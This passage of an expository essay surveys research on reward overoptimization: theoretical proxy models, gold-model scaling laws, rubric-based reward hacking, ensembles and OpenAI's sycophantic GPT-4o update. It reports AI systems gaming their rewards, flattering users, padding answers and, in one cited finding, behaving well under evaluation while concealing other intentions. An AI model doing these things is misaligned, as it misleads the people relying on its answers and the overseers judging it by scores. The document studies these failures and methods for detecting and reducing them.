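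## What a designer can and cannot know about a black-box optimizer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot will raise the proxy, which still lets them make two kinds of claim. Some hold for every optimization sequence, such as Theorem 2, which guarantees a loss. Others describe the worst possible sequence and so give a lower bound on the designer's utility. The model does not assign probabilities to sequences, so the designer cannot say what a typical robot would do.

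A designer who hopes to gain from the robot needs a lower bound on utility that is higher than the utility of the initial state. Proposition 3 shows that no such bound exists, even for a designer who can intervene.

### The guaranteed gain is zero

Suppose the designer can check on the robot at regular intervals. At each check, the designer sees everything that has happened to the world so far, then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or sends an OFF signal that stops all change. A loss is no longer certain, because the designer can stop the robot before a loss occurs. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 3, the strategy with the best worst case is to send the OFF signal immediately, for a gain of zero.

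The proof uses one attribute j that the proxy includes and one attribute k that it omits. The robot raises j at the rate ε and lowers k at the rate 1/ε, where ε is a small positive number. The proxy rises throughout, which is consistent with the one thing the designer knows about the robot. But however short the interval before the next check, true utility falls if ε is small enough.

In the recommender example, advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and well-being start at 1, 1, 7 and 7. With ε = 0.1, revenue rises by 0.1 and diversity falls by 10 per unit of time. After half a unit of time, the proxy has risen from 2 to 2.05 and true utility has fallen from 16 to 11.05. If the designer checks ten times as often, a robot with ε = 0.01 can do the same damage before the first check.

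The designer in this argument can see every attribute, including those the proxy omits, but better monitoring would not help because the harm comes before the first chance to react. Limiting the robot's speed would cap the loss in each interval, but the best guaranteed gain would still be zero. For example, a robot that can lower diversity by at most 1 per unit of time can still lower it by that much while raising revenue by almost nothing. The proof does require some attribute missing from the proxy to start above its lower bound, since otherwise the robot could not lower any of them.

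Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result "unsatisfying and unsurprising". It depends on a robot that wastes almost everything it takes from one attribute, and they then exclude such robots.

### Efficient robots

Their efficiency assumption compares each state the robot might reach with the alternatives. A state s is efficiently reachable from the initial state s(0) if it is feasible and no other feasible state s′ meets both of these conditions:

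- the proxy is at least as high at s′ as at s;
- every attribute is at least as close to its initial value at s′ as at s, and at least one is strictly closer.

An efficient robot moves only through efficiently reachable states, which means it never disturbs the world more than its proxy score requires. When it receives a new proxy, its efficiency is judged from the state the world is in at that moment.

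This table applies the test to several states of the recommender example, all compared with the start at (1, 1, 7, 7).

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility | Efficiently reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | No, the initial state has the same proxy value |
| (5, 5, 7.07, 0) | 10 | 17.07 | No, (5, 5, 7, 1) has the same proxy value with less change |
| (5, 5, 7, 1) | 10 | 18 | Yes |
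| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | Yes |

Efficiency rules out a robot that destroys diversity and well-being before raising revenue, or one that lowers an attribute and leaves the freed resources unused. It also rules out beneficial side effects, because raising diversity above 7 would change the world more than the proxy requires.

In the last row, the proxy is at its maximum but the designer has lost utility, so an efficient robot can still overoptimize. Efficiency also doesn't determine which unmentioned attribute is reduced to raise the proxy, as the two states with a proxy value of 10 show. It only ensures that the reduction is no larger than the resource constraint requires. Since the early trades are good, efficiency can support a guarantee near the initial state if the designer chooses the attributes well.

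It is doubtful that real systems are efficient in this sense. The proxy assigns the same value to a wasteful state and a careful one, so it does not itself reward efficiency. A household robot that knocks over a vase on the way to the coffee machine scores the same as one that walks around it. Maximizing the proxy discourages waste only when the waste slows the robot down or uses up something it needs. Otherwise the designer has to build in the restraint or observe it, which requires knowing more about the robot than that it raises the proxy.

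### What a rising score shows

In practice, a designer rarely sees every attribute and relies mostly on the proxy score. Very different states, such as (1, 1, 7, 7) and (1, 1, 0, 0), can have the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models. A reward compresses many features of an answer into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may earn the same score.

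The standard safeguard in machine learning is to test a system on examples it did not see in training. This catches overfitting, where a system memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization. An overoptimized system also earns more proxy reward on new examples, so this test does not detect it.

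A second, independently trained measure can reveal part of the problem. Lambert reports an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This method exposes errors peculiar to one reward model but not errors common to both, such as rewarding flattery because the people who supplied the preferences liked it.

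### A gold model in place of people

A researcher has to measure true reward many times during optimization to see where it begins to fall, which is expensive if each measurement means asking people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They treated its scores as true utility and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

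Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had a language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. It is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold reward R:

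best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold reward is set so that R = 0 for the original model. The coefficients α and β are positive in the curves that rise and fall, and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward first rises, and β how strongly further optimization pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and would return to zero at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and would return to zero about 2.7 times as far out. (Gao and colleagues doubt this second formula very near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

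Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for n up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to d even after the gold reward peaked.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the gold reward fell less steeply. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model being optimized mattered little, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both models reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

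Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so the gold score always rises, but by less than the proxy score. It rises half as much if the gold score and the noise have equal variance. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. They note the resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy also does not depend on something that matters.

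Gao and colleagues' experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model that labels its training data, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. Human labellers sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right. Lambert's example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model endorsed a user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. He suggests that preference data can encourage such answers by giving support more weight than accuracy. A proxy that copied such preferences perfectly would show no decline in the experiment. The gold model and the proxies also had similar architectures, so they may have shared errors. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

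### Later work on the curves

Recent work supports the early part of the curve and qualifies the rest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the square root from a simple model in which the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. Let σ be the standard deviation of those rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the preference data and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

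σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound has this form because the best of m such draws exceeds the average by roughly σ√(2 log m), and M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the bound.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and √log M increases by only about 40 per cent over that range. For their smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They have not tested the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxy.

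The theory explains why gains slow down and stop, but not why they reverse. In the proof that the bound is attainable up to a constant, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data. Optimizing such an estimate never lowers true reward on average. A decline requires a proxy that systematically overrates the answers that optimization selects.

A designer cannot tell just from a proxy's imperfection how true reward will change as optimization increases. Lambert's description of overoptimization as "fundamental and unavoidable" when people train on a learned reward is a reasonable warning, but not every imperfect proxy makes true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, yet it ranks every answer correctly and does no harm.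 The paper also reports an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods that select among a model's answers. Depending on the conditions, true reward may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover.

A proxy's accuracy on fixed examples is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only a verdict. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters served as the gold standard. The judges that reasoned agreed with it more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict produced writers with a higher peak gold rating. Further training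 raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2 to 82.3 per cent, but the earlier version trained a better writer.

Raychev and colleagues also found a larger effect of model size than Gao and colleagues had, though the results don't directly contradict each other because Gao and colleagues compared distances in KL divergence instead of numbers of steps. With a reasoning judge of fixed size, the two smallest writers were still near their best when training ended after about 460 steps. A writer with 4 billion parameters peaked around step 320, and one with 8 billion around step 130. Under the judges that gave only a verdict, larger writers simply reached higher ratings. Whether a stronger system overoptimizes sooner seems to depend on the proxy it trains against.

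These results rely on a synthetic gold standard, which is a weakness. In one setting, when the gold rating was at its highest, 94 per cent of the sampled stories opened with the same line, which few human readers would welcome. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare the best stories from the two kinds of training. It picked those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to show that either kind of training is better.

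### More capable agents and sudden changes

In 2022, Pan and colleagues studied the effect of capability using true rewards they wrote themselves, so they did not need a gold model. They trained agents on their nine faulty proxies and varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

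Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In the Atari game, where the proxy penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised true reward and then lowered it. When simulated cars could control their acceleration more finely, true reward fell while proxy reward stayed about the same, so a designer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline. Better infection data had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic simulation.

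True reward dropped abruptly on four of the nine proxies once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions. In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised average speed because the many cars already on the motorway moved faster, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning of this.

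Greater capability sometimes raised the true reward. One Atari proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level. Since Pan and colleagues built all nine proxies to be faulty, the share that failed doesn't indicate how often ordinary proxies fail.

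Checking that the proxy and the true reward were correlated would not have been enough either. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation early in training and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation fell but in most cases stayed clearly positive, even for agents whose true reward had dropped.

One study tested ways to detect bad agents without access to the true reward. Each detector compared an agent's choices with those of a trusted agent whose performance was acceptable. A detector's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best detector for each task scored between 71 and 89 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which one to trust.

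### Does a trained system maximize its reward?

All the results about the model assume that the robot maximizes the function the designer gave it. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this, because the proxy ranks the candidate answers each time someone uses the system. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the reward determines how training changes the system, but the finished system usually runs without it. The system keeps the habits that earned reward in training, but these may not lead it to pursue the reward in new situations.

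Suppose longer answers always earned more reward during training. The system may have learned to be helpful, to seek a high score or to write at length, and its behaviour in training would look much the same in each case. The difference appears only when a short answer would be better. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system carries the wrong goal from training into new situations. Wang and colleagues list it as closely related to reward hacking, but it differs in that it can occur even if the designer wrote the reward correctly.

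Training can also fall short of the maximum proxy reward, as it did for some of Pan and colleagues' traffic agents. Stopping on the ramp earned more proxy reward than merging, but the smaller networks never learned to stop, which left their passengers better off.

A trained system may not maximize the proxy it was given. If it in effect maximizes some other function V, and V meets the conditions that Theorem 1 places on a proxy, the theorem applies to V, and the attributes missing from V are the ones that decline. But the designer did not choose V and may not know what it omits, and adding an attribute to the proxy may not add it to V. If the system follows habits that don't maximize any such function, the theorems imply neither a loss nor a gain. Guarantees of improvement also no longer hold, because they depend on how the robot responds to the proxy it receives.

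Watching the score also becomes weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues cite findings that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Such models may behave well under evaluation while concealing other intentions, sometimes even after further safety training. If so, a high score in training would not show that the proxy will keep rising once the system is in use.

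Proposition 3 still holds, because allowing more kinds of behaviour cannot improve the worst case. Switching the robot off immediately still guarantees a gain of zero, provided the system does not interfere with the switch.

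## Adding more attributes to the proxy

When a proxy does harm because it omits attributes, the designer can add them. This works in the recommender example, where four attributes count equally and compete for the same budget. A proxy with one attribute leads to a true utility of 10, one with two leads to 14.1, one with three to 17.3, and one with all four to 20, the highest utility the budget allows. The system starts at 16, so the proxy needs at least three attributes to raise utility.

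The squared terms in this example's budget limit how much the designer can lose. A different constraint removes that protection. Suppose true utility is again the sum of four attributes, but the limit is

e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄) ≤ 4.

Every attribute starts at 0 and none can fall below −5. A robot that maximizes the sum of some of the attributes drives the rest down to −5 and divides the budget equally among those in the proxy. The table shows the final true utility in both examples, and in the second example with a lower bound of −10 instead. These values are new calculations with the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, not results from their paper.

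| Attributes in the proxy | Recommender (starts at 16) | Exponential limit, lower bound −5 (starts at 0) | Exponential limit, lower bound −10 (starts at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −13.6 | −28.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | −8.6 | −18.6 |
| 3 | 17.3 | −4.1 | −9.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each added attribute still helps, but a proxy with three of the four attributes does worse at a lower bound of −10 than a proxy with two does at −5. The final utility with three attributes is roughly the lower bound plus 0.86, so it falls without limit as the bound falls. When the bound moves from −5 to −10, the robot gives up five more units of the omitted attribute to raise the proxy by 0.005. Theorem 2 applies to every incomplete proxy, including one that omits a single attribute.

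The second example is a hard test for any proxy because the world starts in the best feasible state, which no robot could improve. If every attribute started at −2 instead, for a utility of −8, the designer would gain from the three-attribute proxy with a lower bound of −5 but lose with a lower bound of −10.

Adding attributes helps in both examples for a general reason. Suppose true utility is a sum of one term per attribute, the proxy copies the terms for the attributes it includes, and the robot's path converges. By Theorem 1, the attributes still missing end at their lower bounds, so they contribute the same amount to true utility with or without the addition. The robot maximizes the rest of true utility, because the new proxy includes all of it. True utility therefore ends at least as high as it would have under the shorter proxy, although it can still end lower than it started.

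This argument assumes that true utility depends on the added item, and that the designer measures it correctly and gives it the right weight. If any of these assumptions fails, adding the item can do harm.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers often reward something only because it leads to what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can keep a robot at an intermediate step, short of the goal. In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant observes her. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, a healthier ice cream would serve her better, but an assistant that treats vegetables as a goal in themselves has no reason to look for one.

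Their main example has three states. The robot starts in a common state, which is worth 0 per step. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the robot to an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. One more move takes it to the terminal goal, which is worth a large amount M, and from there it returns to the common state. The robot can also stay at the instrumental goal for as long as it is running. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, which the robot achieves by always moving on:

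ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, which are not the paper's numbers, the best average is about 0.97. Suppose the designer sets the proxy reward at the instrumental goal to 5 instead of −1 to encourage progress. A robot that keeps moving earns an average proxy reward of about 1.03, but one that stops at the instrumental goal earns 5 at every step. The robot therefore stops there, and the designer receives −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average and worse than if the robot had never left the common state.

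Whether the extra reward does harm depends on how often the robot can reach the terminal goal. The robot stops at the instrumental goal if the proxy reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 with these numbers, so a proxy reward of 0.5 would have been harmless. This threshold falls as the terminal goal becomes reachable less often. Marklund and colleagues use a proxy reward of M/20, which makes the robot stop at the instrumental goal whenever ε is below 1/19.

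Their theorem concerns proxies that mix the reward of a state with its value, meaning what the state is worth once one counts the rewards likely to follow. Up to a change of scale and an added constant, such a proxy equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. For any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the robot ends up at the worst average if M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.03 is enough.

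Conflation can also arise when a reward model is trained on people's comparisons of two short stretches of behaviour. People may well prefer the stretch that ends in a promising position, but the usual method assumes that they judge only the rewards collected within each stretch. Marklund and colleagues analyse the case where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is unlimited data. If people choose by what they expect to follow, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation.

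This has happened in video games. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a learned reward in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In a boat-racing game whose designers added rewards for hitting targets along the course, the agent drove in circles through the same targets and never finished a lap. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward favours sessions in which the patient resists a compulsion for one minute, and a cured patient needs no more sessions, the system can get the most reward by repeating that minute indefinitely.

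In all these cases the robot can reach the real goal only once or rarely, but it can stay at or repeat a promising step towards it without limit. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real rewards. They also point out that designers have good reason to reward progress, because it speeds up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. Roughly, the robot gains reward when it enters a promising state and loses the same reward when it leaves, so it cannot gain by waiting there or going in circles.

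### Rubrics and errors by the grader

Developers of language models now add attributes in large numbers by means of rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one particular question, such as whether the answer mentions a certain symptom. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. If criterion i has weight wᵢ, and gᵢ is 1 when the grader credits it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

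R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Rubrics let developers train models on open-ended questions whose answers no program can check, and anyone can read which qualities earn reward. Rubrics can be long. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sample with about 26 criteria per question.

A high rubric score can be misleading because the grader credited criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these faults separately. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared both graders with a panel of three more capable models, which they did not use in training. The weak grader agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of the medical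 criteria and 76 per cent of the science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects but costs much more to run.

To measure grader error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 training steps. They calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the grader had begun to credit since the last comparison were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end of training most of the model's newly earned credit did not reflect real improvement. Under the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. The true shares are probably higher, because a credit counted as valid if even one panel member accepted it.

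Results in medicine were similar on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. The problem remained when larger models were trained: with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of new credits in medicine that were wrong rose by about 25 points, similar to the rise with 7 billion.

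The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. In 36 per cent of the wrong credits, the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it inferred content that the answer never stated, and in 29 per cent it accepted an answer on roughly the right topic in place of the exact claim.

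Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect, without the panel, when training stops helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising until the end of training or nearly the end. The check costs much less than a panel, but it relies on the same rubric, so it is unlikely to reveal anything the rubric omits.

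### What the rubric leaves out

Better grading does not fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without a rubric.

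The panel also rated particular qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help to explain these changes, because about 90 per cent of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent went to criteria that check whether claims are true or that forbid something. People can easily list what a good answer should include, but they cannot list every way it might be misleading or padded.

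This closely resembles the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Completeness trades off against conciseness, and the rubrics rewarded completeness almost exclusively. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less imbalanced, but they still put 76 per cent of the weight on what an answer contains.

The strong grader roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine compared with the weak one, and cut it by about four-fifths in science. But Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rebalanced rubrics, so the evidence that the rubrics' imbalance caused the remaining decline is only correlational. They also trained each configuration only once and relied on language models to judge quality.

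### Easy criteria that make up for a critical one

The way a reward combines criteria can do harm even if the criteria stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline in the quality of medical answers to combining criteria in a weighted sum, where points lost on one criterion can be recovered on any other. Suppose one of ten equally weighted criteria is to tell the user to call an ambulance. An answer that gives this instruction and meets three other criteria scores 0.4. An answer that omits it but meets six easier criteria, such as a reminder to drink water, scores 0.6. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder takes almost none, so training favours the reminder.

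The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the detailed HealthBench criteria, the kind that training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

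The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. A designer can run this kind of test on any rubric with little effort.

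To test whether summing the criteria had lowered appropriateness, the researchers sorted the criteria into a few groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Meeting one criterion then raises the expected reward only to the extent that the answer is likely to meet the others in its group. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained model. Having the grader read the whole list and give a single score raised it to 36.7. Making answers 42 per cent shorter raised it only to 27.1, and changing the weights lowered it slightly, to 25.3.

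The paper's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition, such as advice that delays urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage. This combination is better than the weighted sum's, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The researchers attribute the remaining gap to summing across groups, which still lets an answer make up for failing one group by satisfying another. Their results cast some doubt on this, because a version with a single group, where no such compensation is possible, did no better, at 36.9. The rest of the decline may therefore come from things that no criterion penalizes, as Mahmoud and colleagues proposed. The two explanations are compatible, and the figures for medicine suggest that each accounts for part of the loss.

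The effect also varies by subject. Training on weighted sums lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points. The judges add further uncertainty. When two language models compared the science answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. They agreed much more on medicine, where both preferred the untrained model.

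### Leaving criteria out at random

If a model learns to exploit particular criteria, the designer can vary which criteria count toward the reward, so that the model can depend on them less. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a new random selection of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to each question, and all 16 are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair.

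Dropping each criterion with probability f changes the noise in the reward but not, on average, which answers it favours. An answer's expected advantage over the other answers is multiplied by 1 − f, and the algorithm then rescales the advantages anyway. An answer that is ahead because of one heavily weighted criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion is dropped, whereas an answer that is better on many criteria usually stays ahead. A trick such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, which satisfies a criterion like "well-organized", is therefore rewarded less reliably. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

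They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and evaluated them with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without dropout reached its best score from the stronger judge after about 200 steps, then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With about half the criteria dropped, it lost 16.4 points. Dropout raised the average score over the last 200 steps by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, depending on the model's size and the share of criteria dropped. Each model's highest score was about the same with and without dropout, so a designer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout.

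Dropping too many criteria also lowers the score. When Yang and colleagues removed 60 per cent of the medical criteria, the late score was half a point lower than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. A method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most had an even lower late score, 27.0 against 28.2 for the ordinary rubric. Yang and colleagues suspect that this method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

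Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria express the same requirement and the designer drops each independently with probability one half, the requirement disappears only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes it half the time, and this gave better results in both subjects and at every model size.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Dropout cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins, and distinguishes criteria that a rubric omits from those it states too loosely. In the paper's example of an omission, a rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia receives full marks. In its example of a loose criterion, a rubric about mathematical convergence requires a definition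 without specifying the correct one, so a wrong definition passes.

In their method, a language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion in the rubric and still be bad. If the grader gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets full marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early after three consecutive rounds without a revision.

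They tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. The rubrics ranked 77.1 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0 per cent for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 72.8 per cent when the model wrote test answers without deliberately trying to exploit the rubric. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

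Adding attributes this way is more promising than just making the list longer, because each addition fixes an omission that has already let a bad answer score well. But one language model played every role except the grader's, so a defect that it cannot recognize would go uncorrected. The repaired rubric also still adds up its criteria with equal weights, so an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up for it by meeting easy ones.

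### Several reward models at once

An older approach adds reward models instead of criteria. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) adapted the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues. They trained five small reward models on the same preference data, varying only the random starting point and the order of the examples. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest score, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty that grows with the disagreement among the models.

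The average gives the least protection, because one model that badly overrates an answer can still raise it. The other two combinations are more cautious. When Coste and colleagues picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither showed any overoptimization, even after a quarter of the training data had been deliberately mislabelled. The average did overoptimize on the mislabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the cautious combinations reduced overoptimization but prevented it only together with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

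Like Bai and colleagues' pair of reward models, an ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members share. If all five models leave out the same attribute, their lowest score does too, and Theorem 1 applies to that score if it applies to each model separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a 2024 study by Eisenstein and colleagues that is consistent with this limit. The study found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

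### The GPT-4o update

In one commercial system, an added signal may have weakened the ones already there. In April 2025 OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse users' delusions, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

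A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal was informative. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. This can happen whenever a designer adds a term to a weighted reward. Even if the old terms stay the same, they account for a smaller share of the total, so the system can make up for doing worse on them by doing well on the new one.

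OpenAI called this an early assessment. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed. It did not publish the weights or any test of the new signal alone, so the case illustrates the mechanism, but we can't tell from it how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

OpenAI's checks before release did not reveal the problem. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and its other behavioural tests looked good. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but OpenAI judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the measure that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when the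 measurements look good.

Users' satisfaction is itself a goal for OpenAI, so their ratings were a relevant signal to add. If OpenAI's account is right, the company gave the ratings too much influence relative to the other signals.

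## Proxies that mention everything but weigh it wrongly

A proxy that includes every attribute can still give them the wrong weights. What this costs depends on how fast true utility falls when the robot neglects something. Suppose the robot divides a fixed budget among several attributes and spends the share fⱼ on attribute j. True utility is

U = Σ wⱼ log fⱼ,

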